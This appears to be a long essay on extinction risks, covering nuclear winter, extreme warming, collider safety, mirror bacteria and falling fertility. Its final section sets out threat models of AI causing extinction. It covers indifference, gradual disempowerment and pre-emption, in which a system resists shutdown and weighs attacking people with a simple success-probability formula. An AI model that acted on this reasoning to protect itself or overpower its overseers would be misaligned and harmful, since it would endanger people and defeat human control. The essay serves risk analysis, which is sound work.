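Burning cities produce soot. If the soot stays below about 12 km, rain washes most of it out within weeks. Above that height, sunlight warms it and lifts it further, and it can shade the whole planet for years. The severity of a nuclear winter therefore depends on how much of a city burns, how much soot the fire makes and how high the soot rises.

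Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how nuclear war would affect the food supply. In their largest scenario, Russia fights the United States and its allies, and 4,400 warheads kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied have no food. Three or four years after the war, the world's main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food, but that people would eat half the grain they now feed to animals.

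In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected far less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. But they modelled a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each use 50 bombs about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, so their result does not directly contradict the figure of five billion. In *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, Hess (2020) more fairly compares it with a study of the same war by Mills and colleagues (2014).

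| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot produced | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Type of fire | Firestorms in dense cities | Mass fires in a suburb modelled on Atlanta |
| Where the soot goes | 60–70% reaches the stratosphere within a couple of weeks | Most stays below 9 km, where rain removes 78% in two months |
| Effect on the climate | The coldest average temperatures in 1,000 years, with effects lasting over 20 years | A small cooling, mostly in the Arctic, for up to five years |

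The two groups used the same climate model. When the Los Alamos team put five million tonnes of soot at the height the earlier researchers had chosen, they got much the same cooling, so the dispute is about how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise.

Robock and colleagues objected that the simulated suburb held too little fuel. A firestorm, in which many fires merge into one rising column, needs at least 4 grams of burnable material per square centimetre, and they calculated that the target area had only 0.14. The Los Alamos team had also assumed dry air. In moist air, clouds form inside the smoke and release heat that can carry the smoke higher, as happened in Canadian wildfires in 2017. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues tried larger amounts of fuel and agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. They also accepted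 that their original simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a February 2026 review from Existential Crunch, estimates range from nuclear winter being impossible to its being guaranteed, because researchers do not know how well modern cities burn. The less alarming work from Los Alamos is difficult for outsiders to check because its data and code are hard to obtain. The more alarming studies have their own weakness, since a small number of researchers produced most of them and many use the same underlying simulations.

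The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) contains no new modelling, but it finds that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvests. It also says that earlier researchers often assumed too many weapons. Its example of a large war uses 2,000 warheads. If the amount of soot shrank in proportion to the number of warheads, which it might not, Xia's 150 million tonnes would become about 68 million. That is between the 150 million tonnes of the Xia team's largest scenario and the 47 million tonnes of another, in which 2.5 billion people have no food.

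*Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption*, newer work from the University of Exeter, uses a different climate model to simulate a small nuclear war on that border. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1°C in the first year and Russia by about 5°C, and the effects lasted about six years. Using a second model makes the climate calculations more trustworthy, but it cannot show how much soot a burning city would send up. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report on the whole question in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

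### Why most researchers stop short of extinction

After the largest war in Xia's study, about 1.4 billion people would still have food, or roughly a billion if everyone killed directly would otherwise have been among them. This is one of the study's more hopeful cases without food trade, so the real number could be lower. The war would also damage industry, and Existential Crunch cites research suggesting that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other farm supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, with part of that loss adding to the damage from cold. If that reduced the number of people with food by a further 70%, between 300 and 400 million would still have enough to eat.

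The crop losses are greatest in the far north. In Australia, the wheat harvest in the model shrinks only a little or even grows, and New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both would probably receive refugees, and neither could easily replace imported fuel and machinery. But the species would survive if just one such place could keep feeding a fraction of its people.

Fishing would help a little, but participants in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) expected damage to fish stocks to limit how much seafood could replace lost crops. That limit would be a huge problem for billions of people, but much less of one for a few thousand on an island. Existential Crunch also describes modelling in which countries keep trading, move crops to warmer places and grow seaweed, which prevents many or perhaps all of the famine deaths. It is hard to believe that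 countries would cooperate so much just after a nuclear war, but avoiding extinction would take far less cooperation.

The other effects of the war would not obviously kill all the survivors. Damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light, but *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would cause at most 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. This estimate does not allow for deaths from the war itself or from famine. Fallout would be worst near the explosions, and distance would reduce the dose but not protect people completely. The University of Exeter team found that about 40% of the long-lived radioactive material could come down in the southern hemisphere.

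None of this work estimates the probability of extinction, so it cannot replace the 0.1% assumed in the Cuban Missile Crisis calculation. The more serious danger may be a later disaster striking weakened survivors, a scenario RAND's team described.

### How hot is too hot?

Climate change is an unintended side effect of activities such as burning coal and driving cars. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that the climate could be more sensitive than expected, in which case these activities may already be far more dangerous than people realise.

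Heat kills most directly by stopping the body from cooling itself. In hot weather people lose heat mainly by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Researchers therefore use the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which shows how far evaporation can cool a surface. Human skin is normally about 35°C. Once the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water can no longer lose heat and will die after some hours. Laboratory tests on young adults doing light activity suggest that the body starts to overheat at a lower wet-bulb temperature, about 31°C in humid conditions.

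In 2010 the climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated that some regions would begin to exceed the 35°C wet-bulb limit with about 7°C of global warming. With 11 or 12°C of warming, the area past the limit would include the places where most people now live.

Could the world get that hot? Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. "Likely" means at least two chances in three, so the true figure could well lie outside the range. For other concentrations the usual approximation is:

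warming = S × log₂(C/280)

S is the sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, and 280 is the pre-industrial level. At 1,200 parts per million, a little over two doublings, the likely range of sensitivity gives 5.2 to 8.4°C of warming. That would be catastrophic for much of the tropics, but most of the world would stay below the heat limit for human survival.

Warming could be worse if carbon dioxide broke up the low clouds that cover large parts of the subtropical oceans and reflect sunlight back into space. These clouds last because their tops lose heat upwards, which keeps the air beneath them churning and supplies them with moisture from the sea. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead slow that heat loss. In a model by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019), the clouds break up once carbon dioxide passes roughly 1,200 to 1,300 parts per million, and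 the extra sunlight warms the planet by another 8°C. The clouds return only after carbon dioxide falls well below the level at which they broke up.

Simply adding the 8°C to the figures above gives a total of 13 to 16°C, more than enough to make most of today's inhabited places deadly. But the team simulated only a small patch of cloud in detail, represented the rest of the climate very simply, and acknowledge large uncertainties. Carbon dioxide is now at about 430 parts per million and rising by around 3 a year. At that pace, it would take more than 250 years to reach the threshold of 1,200. Faster growth in emissions, or large releases from thawing permafrost, would shorten that time.

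### The worst cases for the climate

Kemp, Xu and colleagues call the worst outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored". Their argument depends more on the indirect effects of warming than on heatstroke. Failed harvests could lead to wars, and states struggling with one disaster might be unable to deal with a pandemic. They want researchers to study such combinations, along with high levels of warming, even if the probability is low.

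Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that climate change is very unlikely to kill everyone directly, in large part because people could move to cooler places. Even if the planet warmed by 13°C, the poles and high mountains would still be cooler than the tropics, and people could also shelter indoors from the worst heat. Mammals, including early primates, lived through a period about 50 million years ago when the world was more than 10°C warmer than in preindustrial times and palms grew near the Arctic. However, those animals had far longer to adjust and did not depend on crops.

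Ord and Kemp disagree less than they seem to. Ord still puts the chance that climate change will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000, and Kemp's argument doesn't depend on heat killing everyone directly. They disagree mainly about how much attention to give chains of events whose likelihood nobody can yet estimate. Past collapses give Kemp some support, since societies often failed under several pressures at once. But to cause extinction, each link in such a chain would have to hold everywhere. A drought that starts a war in one region would not by itself depopulate Patagonia or Siberia, and people would have decades of warning as the world warmed.

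### Could an experiment destroy the Earth?

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, but they calculated that it could not. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that the project would have stopped if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made up the number.

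A similar worry arose around 1999 over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a tiny black hole, set off vacuum decay, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. No evidence suggests that any of this can happen, but the question was reasonable because the experiment was new.

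The best reassurance about colliders comes from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. Some have far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a world, they should have done so many times already. The Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it, has survived them for 4.5 billion years.

The Earth's own survival is open to the objection about selection effects, so Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects whose destruction would have left people alive to see it. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay would give no such warning, so for that they relied on their limit of about one natural catastrophe in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety report had estimated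 that nature would trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators. The yearly risk from accelerators is therefore at most:

1 / (1,000 × 1,000,000,000) = 1 in a trillion

The comparison is imperfect. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon throws debris forward at great speed, which might break up a strangelet before it could do harm. In a collider, beams meet head-on and can leave debris almost at rest. The limits depend on assumptions about such details.

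### What Kent objected to

Kent did not think the collider was likely to destroy the Earth, and wrote that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But Kent objected to how physicists had decided what level of risk was acceptable. Two groups had calculated upper limits on the risk and suggested that these limits alone showed the experiment was safe. Multiplying each limit by the world's population, then about six billion, gives the number of deaths to expect on average if the risk were that high.

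| Limit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group's most cautious, over ten years | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| CERN group's main figure, over ten years | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Tegmark and Bostrom, for one year | 1 in a trillion | 0.006 |

Kent argued that a limit of 1 in 50 million could not be enough on its own, because it allows an expected 120 deaths, and no government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. The CERN group had written that the limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but if the risk were at the limit, the Earth would have a 63% chance of being destroyed in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven group's report went further and described limits as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised such remarks, the group withdrew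 them and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. By then, officials had already used the original version to help justify going ahead.

Kent proposed borrowing a standard from British rules on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million a year. An accident that killed everyone would be over a billion times as bad, so by the same reasoning its probability should be below about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter.

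By that standard, even Tegmark and Bostrom's limit, published two years later, is 1,000 times too high. The standard seems too demanding if it means stopping every experiment that lacks such a proof. Kent acknowledges that research has benefits, and that some people would accept any new risk far smaller than the natural ones. One in a trillion is 10,000 times lower than the yearly chance of a 10 km asteroid impact that Kent cites. The theoretical reasons to think these disasters won't happen also deserve a lot of weight, though they are hard to quantify.

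The criticism of how the risk was assessed is harder to answer. The institutions that wanted to run the experiments chose the physicists who judged the risk, and nobody had agreed beforehand on what level of risk would be too high. The collider then operated for more than two decades without harm, but this doesn't show that the risk was low, because nobody would have survived to observe the catastrophe if it had happened.

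### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life uses left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the reverse. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 leading experts thought it would take at least another ten years.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including several who had hoped to make mirror bacteria, published a warning in *Science* (Adamala et al., 2024). They had concluded that the bacteria might cause harm "of unprecedented scope and scale", even if a laboratory made them for an innocent purpose and released them by mistake.

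The immune system recognises many invaders by the shapes of their molecules. Reversed molecules might not fit the body's sensors, so an infection could grow without a proper immune response. Animals and plants rely on similar recognition, so the group also feared for crops, livestock and wild species. Outdoors, the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack or digest these bacteria, which could then spread like an invasive species.

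Mirror bacteria could avoid several of the obstacles that usually stop a disease from wiping out its host species. If they could live in soil or water, they would not die out as their victims became scarce. The chytrid fungus that infects frogs had a similar advantage. In an ordinary epidemic, some people can usually resist the disease because immune systems differ. Those differences would help much less if mirror bacteria evaded detection by everyone's immune system for the same reason.

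Each step raises serious doubts. Mirror bacteria might grow slowly or starve, since much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and could be enough. Skin and other physical barriers work the same way against any microbe, and parts of the immune system might still detect an infection. An organism that survived in one kind of soil might fail in a desert or on ice. Nobody can test the whole argument without making the organism, so both sides have to reason from separate molecules and ordinary bacteria.

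Other critics worry more about the proposed restrictions. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, argued in 2025 that complete mirror organisms were still a long way off and that broad restrictions would hold back useful research. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and colleagues do not want to stop that work. They asked for an end to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and for funders to refuse to pay for it, unless strong new evidence shows that the bacteria would be safe.

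UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee took a similar position in 2025, recommending a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Its advice does not bind any government. Even so, scientists rarely agree to hold back from a technology before it exists, and the people giving up this research were among those best placed to do it. They acted at the prevention stage, and later defences might be too slow against an organism that spreads by itself.

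### Who would be out of reach?

Extinction in these four cases depends on whether the harm reaches remote places and whether people there could survive it, because no one is hunting down survivors.

| Cause | How it would affect isolated people | Who might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cold, dim sunlight and the end of trade | People in the far south, fishing communities and those with large food stores |
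| Climate change | Heat and failing crops, worst in the tropics | People near the poles, in mountains or in cooled buildings |
| Physics accident | Destruction of the Earth itself | Nobody |
| Mirror bacteria | Infection from soil, water, plants or animals | People in sealed shelters, in places the bacteria could not colonise, or with some resistance |

Living somewhere remote helps most against nuclear war and climate change, in which the last survivors would need food rather than a hiding place. Soot from a nuclear war would spread worldwide in the upper atmosphere, but it would cool some places less than others and would eventually clear. Warming would last much longer but arrive slowly enough for people to move.

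Isolation would protect no one from a physics disaster. Such a disaster is the clearest example of how everyone could die without an agent pursuing them, but it is also the case with the least reason to think it can happen.

Mirror bacteria are the hardest case for the view that extinction requires intent. An island that turned away every ship could keep out a disease that travels with people, but birds or ocean currents might still bring mirror bacteria. A shelter would have to keep the bacteria out of its air, water and crops for as long as they lasted outside, which could be for ever. If the sceptics are right about even one major obstacle to the bacteria, such as food or immunity, many people would probably survive where the bacteria did badly.

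## Could falling birth rates end the species?

Humanity could also die out without a disaster, by having too few children. Couples decide how many children to have for their own reasons, and billions of these decisions determine the size of the next generation.

Replacement fertility is the average number of births per woman that keeps a population the same size in the long run, without migration. In countries with low death rates it is about 2.1, slightly more than two because women have about 106 boys for every 100 girls and a few girls die before they can have children. *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* (Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues, 2025) puts replacement fertility at 3.3 where only 60% of children survive to adulthood.

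If fertility stays below replacement, deaths eventually exceed births, and, as with other species, a large population only delays the end. If eight billion people shrink by 1% a year, the number left after t years is:

8,000,000,000 × 0.99^t

This reaches one person after roughly 2,300 years. Starting with 80 billion people would add only about 230 years.

The table shows how long different fertility rates would take, assuming a replacement level of 2.1 and 30 years between generations.

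| Births per woman | Each generation compared with the last | Yearly decline | Time for eight billion to fall to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 95% | 0.16% | 14,000 years |
| 1.8 | 86% | 0.5% | 4,400 years |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1.1% | 2,000 years |
| 1.0 | 48% | 2.4% | 920 years |
| 0.8 | 38% | 3.2% | 710 years |

*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) uses a more detailed model and gets similar results. At 1.35 births per woman, the population falls below 10,000 by the year 3000, and at 0.6 it does so in 2434.

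### Where the world is heading

*World Population Prospects 2024*, the current set of United Nations projections, gives an 80% chance that the world's population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. In the main projection, the population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Fertility falls from 2.25 births per woman to 1.84 over the same period.

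The world's population may peak much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (*Terra Incognita*, 2026) think humanity is probably below replacement fertility already. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris (*Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). In recent data, 37 countries recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

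Under either projection, billions of people would still be alive in 2100, so a prediction of extinction depends on fertility over the following centuries.

### The year 2394

In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) calculate that the last people could die by 2394 if the current decline in birth rates continues. They measure fertility with the child-adult ratio, the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44. The ratio fell 7.5%, from 0.197 in 2019 to 0.183 in 2024.

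Their projection repeats three steps for every five-year period:

1. Move each age group forward five years and subtract deaths. The world had 673.6 million children under five in 2019 and 667.8 million aged five to nine in 2024, so about 99.1% of each later group of young children survives the same step.
2. Multiply the number of people aged 15 to 44 by the child-adult ratio to get the new under-fives.
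3. Cut the ratio by another 7.5%.

| Year | World population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 16.7 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

By 2359 everyone left would be at least 65. Swanson and Tayman think humanity might die out around then, because no younger people would be left to care for them. Using UN data instead of US Census Bureau figures moves the final date from 2394 to 2430.

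Changing the data makes little difference because the result comes mostly from the third step. Cutting the ratio by 7.5% every five years halves it about every 44 years. If births per woman fell at the same pace, the world average would be about 0.7 in 2100, lower than South Korea's rate today. By 2224 it would be 0.1, so at least nine in ten women would have no children. Swanson and Tayman give reasons to expect fertility to stay low, but none to expect it to keep falling towards zero. They also took the trend from a single five-year period, which included the COVID-19 pandemic.

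Swanson and Tayman point out that the UN's projection would also end in extinction if extended far enough. But if fertility settled at the 1.84 that the UN expects for 2100, the population would take about another 5,200 years to fall to one person. If fertility returned to replacement level, the decline would stop. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that their projection leaves out uncertainty and recommend testing other paths for fertility and mortality. Their calculation of the 2394 date is therefore correct, but it depends on a very unlikely assumption.

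### Why a tiny population may need more than 2.1

Cuaresma and colleagues conclude that a population needs more than about 2.7 births per woman to avoid extinction. This is higher than the usual replacement level of 2.1 because it allows for the bad luck that can wipe out a small population.

The model follows the descendants of one woman. Each woman has a random number of children, with an average of b. When b is two, 14% of women have none. Each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and nobody dies young. The line ends when a generation has no males or no females.

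A simple calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose that a woman's daughters can continue the line only if she also has at least one son. She has b/2 daughters on average, and her chance of having a son is 1 − e^(−b/2). The line just replaces itself when:

(b/2) × (1 − e^(−b/2)) = 1

The solution is b = 2.7 children per woman. At an average of 2.1, about 35% of women would have no sons, so their daughters would not count.

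In a large population, a woman without brothers can find a partner from another family, so the threshold falls back to the ordinary replacement rate. Even in the simulations by Cuaresma and colleagues, 6 of 100 family lines with an average of 2.1 births survived and kept growing. The 2.7 figure therefore applies to very small, isolated communities. The team considers immediate human extinction unlikely.

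### Henry Gee's 10,000 years

The evolutionary biologist Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, expects humans to disappear within 10,000 years. In *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire* (2025), he points to falling fertility combined with low genetic diversity, dependence on a few crops and environmental damage.

Gee's date for human extinction comes partly from a statistical method devised by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, according to a review, Open Forum's *End of the species* (2025). The method assumes that we are probably not living in the first or last 2.5% of our species' history. For a species 300,000 years old, that leaves between about 7,700 and 11.7 million more years. Gee chooses a figure near the bottom of this range, "with suitable hand-waving". Applying the rule from the Doomsday argument to years instead of births gives only a 3% chance of extinction in the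 next 10,000 years, so the case for an early end has to rest on the other evidence. In a 2021 interview with RNZ, *Why Homo sapiens are doomed to go extinct*, Gee suggested a much earlier date, a few hundred to 1,000 years away.

Falling fertility is the best-supported part of Gee's argument. Gee expects the population to fall to as few as one billion by 2300, partly because women have more control over their lives and people start families later. That would still be about as many people as were alive in 1800.

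In *How Humanity Can Change Course From Inevitable Extinction*, Gee notes that one troupe of wild chimpanzees in West Africa has more genetic variation than all of humanity, and argues that this lack of variation makes people unusually prone to disease. In the next step of the argument, as The Arts Desk describes it, a shrinking humanity breaks up into isolated, genetically similar groups that die out one by one. But humans also had little genetic diversity when they spread across the world and grew to eight billion. Low diversity would become more dangerous if small groups lost contact with each other, which a lower birth rate doesn't cause by itself.

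Gee proposes founding space colonies of at least 1,000 people each as a solution. In its review of *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*, Publishers Weekly objects that isolated colonies would have the same weaknesses Gee fears on Earth.

Nine plant species account for 66% of the world's crop production, according to CGIAR, an agricultural research partnership. Kirkus Reviews cites the Irish potato famine, which followed the failure of one crop whose plants were nearly identical, as an example of the danger Gee describes. A similar disease in wheat could starve a huge number of people, but rice, maize and potatoes would still grow. Falling fertility would also ease this problem, since one billion people could feed themselves from a fraction of today's farmland.

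### Pollution and sperm counts

Low fertility would be harder to reverse if people wanted children but could not have them. Some researchers suspect that endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones, make it harder to conceive. A 2023 review led by the epidemiologist Hagai Levine, which Swanson and Tayman cite, estimated that average sperm concentrations roughly halved between 1973 and 2018.

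Critics question whether older and newer sperm counts are comparable, because laboratories changed their methods and the men they tested were not a random sample. A lower average count does not reduce births by the same proportion, since men can father children across a wide range of sperm counts. Gee considers falling sperm production one cause of low fertility but says nobody knows why it is happening. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it is too early to call these chemicals an extinction threat, though they want more research.

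### Could large families reverse the decline?

An average birth rate can include groups with very different rates. Suppose that 99% of eight billion people have 1.5 children per woman and the other 1% have three, and that all children follow their parents' example. The majority shrinks by 29% a generation while the minority grows by 43%. The total population falls to about 1.7 billion after some 200 years, when the minority is about half of humanity, and then starts to rise.

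*Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) finds a similar result in a model of how parents pass on their culture. In the model, religious communities with high fertility gain a larger share of the population and eventually make it grow. The paper concludes that extinction is unlikely even if fertility remains below replacement in every country.

Inherited differences in fertility could have the same effect. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, assume that family size is partly heritable. This assumption raises their projected world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, according to Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?*

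But these predictions fail if too many children adopt the habits of the majority. In the example, a group that has three children per woman must keep more than 70% of them to grow, because 70% of three is 2.1, the replacement level. The link between parents' and children's family sizes is also weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each additional sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility. At that rate, a person with five siblings would have only about 17% more children than a person with one.

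*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Population Growth* (Arenberg and colleagues, 2022) examines 48 countries with about 60% of the world's births and finds that fertility is falling among their high-fertility groups. If every group eventually drops below replacement, the population will decline even if the more fertile groups make up a growing share of it. But extinction would require every group to stay below replacement. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which low fertility lasts only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing. If one community resisted these lifestyles for long enough, everyone alive could eventually be descended from it.

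### Could people choose to have more children?

Governments have had little success in raising births. Singapore committed almost S$7 billion (about US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, but its fertility had already fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 births per woman in a decade. The incentives may have prevented a larger fall, but they have not brought fertility close to the replacement level.

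Some policies that appear to raise birth rates only change when women have children. If a bonus persuades women to have a child at 29 instead of 31, births rise for a few years and then drop back, without anyone having an extra child. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) therefore look at how many children women have over their lifetimes. Policies can greatly change annual birth rates without much effect on this number, and where it has fallen low, it has not rebounded.

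There is also no reason to expect fertility to settle at replacement automatically, as Weil (2024) argues in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*. Couples deciding whether to have a third child have to consider their own time and money, and they seldom think about the future size of humanity. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound at most unless society changes a great deal, though they think AI or a shift in the population's make-up could alter this.

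Culture can change without a government planning it. American fertility rose from a little over two births per woman in the 1930s to more than 3.5 in the late 1950s. That baby boom began from a higher level than many countries have today, so it doesn't show that those countries will recover. But the change they need may be smaller than it sounds. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick point out that because children come in whole numbers, it takes little to move fertility from 1.8 to 1.3. Fertility would fall that far if five women in ten had one child fewer, and would return to 1.8 if five in ten had one more.

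People would also have a very long time to respond. At a decline of 1% a year, the population would still be about a million after 900 years. They might not use that time, since low fertility resembles a commons risk, like climate change. But to stop the decline they would need only about half a child more per woman on average, whereas the survivors of a nuclear winter would have to restore what they had lost. The species could continue even if just one community of a few thousand people managed this and kept it up.

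## Could artificial intelligence cause extinction without aiming at it?

People could respond to a falling birth rate for centuries with nothing working against them, but a sufficiently capable artificial intelligence might resist efforts to prevent extinction, or make people powerless without resisting them. Researchers have described three ways AI could cause extinction even if no human wanted it and no machine had it as a final goal: indifference, pre-emption and gradual disempowerment. A machine's "goal" here means the outcome its actions tend to bring about, whether or not it has feelings or wishes.

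### Indifference

A system might ruin the human environment while pursuing something else. The argument has five premises:

1. Someone builds a system whose goal does not include keeping people alive.
2. The system can advance its goal by using land, energy or materials on a vast scale.
3. Doing so would make every place where people could live uninhabitable.
4. The system does not need people, or fails to take that need into account.
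5. People cannot stop the system or adapt in time.

People have driven other species extinct without aiming to. The Xerces blue, a butterfly of San Francisco's coastal dunes, died out in the early 1940s after the city had spread over most of its habitat. The builders wanted houses, and the butterfly could neither stop them nor live elsewhere. Pigeons and rats do very well in the same city, because species with small ranges are the most vulnerable to building. Humans live on almost every kind of land, so an AI system could wipe them out in this way only if it had as much power over the whole Earth as the builders had over a few square kilometres of dunes.

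Heat gives some idea of the scale. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and people now use about 20 trillion watts. Each doubling of carbon dioxide traps about 3.9 watts per square metre and, at a middling climate sensitivity, warms the planet by 3°C. Warming it by 12°C, enough to make most of today's inhabited places deadly, would therefore take:

4 × 3.9 watts per square metre × 510 trillion square metres ≈ 8,000 trillion watts

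That is 400 times present energy use, and it would have to come from sources other than sunlight. If energy use doubled every ten years, it would reach that level in about 86 years, and the poles would still be cooler than the tropics.

Everyone would notice an expansion on that scale, so the argument depends heavily on the fifth premise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that people tend to avoid and discourage harmful activities, so a catastrophic one must either need very little help from people or get around their opposition. A system that builds factories would need a lot of help at first. If people could not stop it later, that would probably be because it had acted against them or they had already given up control. The argument from indifference therefore usually depends on one of the other two arguments.

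### Pre-emption

A system might instead kill people because they could get in its way:

1. A system has a goal that its makers did not intend.
2. People could switch it off, change its goal or build a rival, and it would then achieve less.
3. The system can work this out and plan accordingly.
4. Killing everyone would prevent interference better than hiding, persuading people or making itself hard to switch off.
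5. The system can kill everyone and keep running afterwards.

The second premise is true of almost any goal, because a system that is no longer running can do little to achieve its goal. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, which means that the same intermediate steps can be useful for very different final goals.

The fourth premise is much less certain. Suppose that a system achieves its goal if nobody stops it and achieves nothing if somebody does, and that people will switch it off if it attacks them and fails. Let q be the chance that they stop it if it leaves them alone, and s the chance that an attack succeeds. Attacking is the better plan only if:

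s > 1 − q

If people have a 10% chance of stopping the system, an attack makes sense only if its chance of success is above 90%. If people could hardly threaten the system, it would have to be almost certain of winning before an attack made sense.

The motive also weakens as people die. A submarine crew or a remote fishing village could not switch off a distant data centre, so pre-emption explains an attack on governments and engineers better than a hunt for the last survivors. However, survivors' descendants might rebuild and interfere centuries later. Even a tiny chance of that could be enough reason for the system to hunt the survivors if doing so took very few resources.

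If an AI system killed people pre-emptively, it would be harder to say whether the deaths were intended. One test of intent is whether the system would have a reason to pursue a village that survived. A pre-emptive system would have one for as long as it treated the villagers as a threat, even though no human had meant it to pursue them, whereas an indifferent system would have none because the deaths were a side effect.

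The AI's makers would still be partly to blame. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classed this danger as an unseen risk, partly because nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. AI companies now publish assessments of the danger, so "accident" would be a better label under the same scheme. Criminal law uses the term recklessness, a category between ignorance and intent, for knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

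### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that remains even if every machine does what its user asks. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these institutions need human work and thought.
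3. As AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may produce those results more effectively.
5. Failure in one institution spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys political influence.
6. People may eventually lose so much influence that they can no longer keep themselves alive.

Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Businesses grow food for people largely because people have wages to spend. If machines did nearly all the work, most people would lose that income unless somebody redistributed the profits. Governments that taxed AI companies instead of workers might resemble oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Automated forces might never refuse orders the way soldiers and police officers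 can.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of this process. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy, or because nobody maintains the supply chains they rely on. The team thinks the process "could plausibly lead to human extinction". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes the process as unintentional and describes a similar path, in which people without jobs cannot afford what they need to survive.

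Rising incomes would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on food, and each year incomes rise by 2% and food prices by 5%. After about 79 years, the same food would take their entire income, even though they would be earning almost five times as much.

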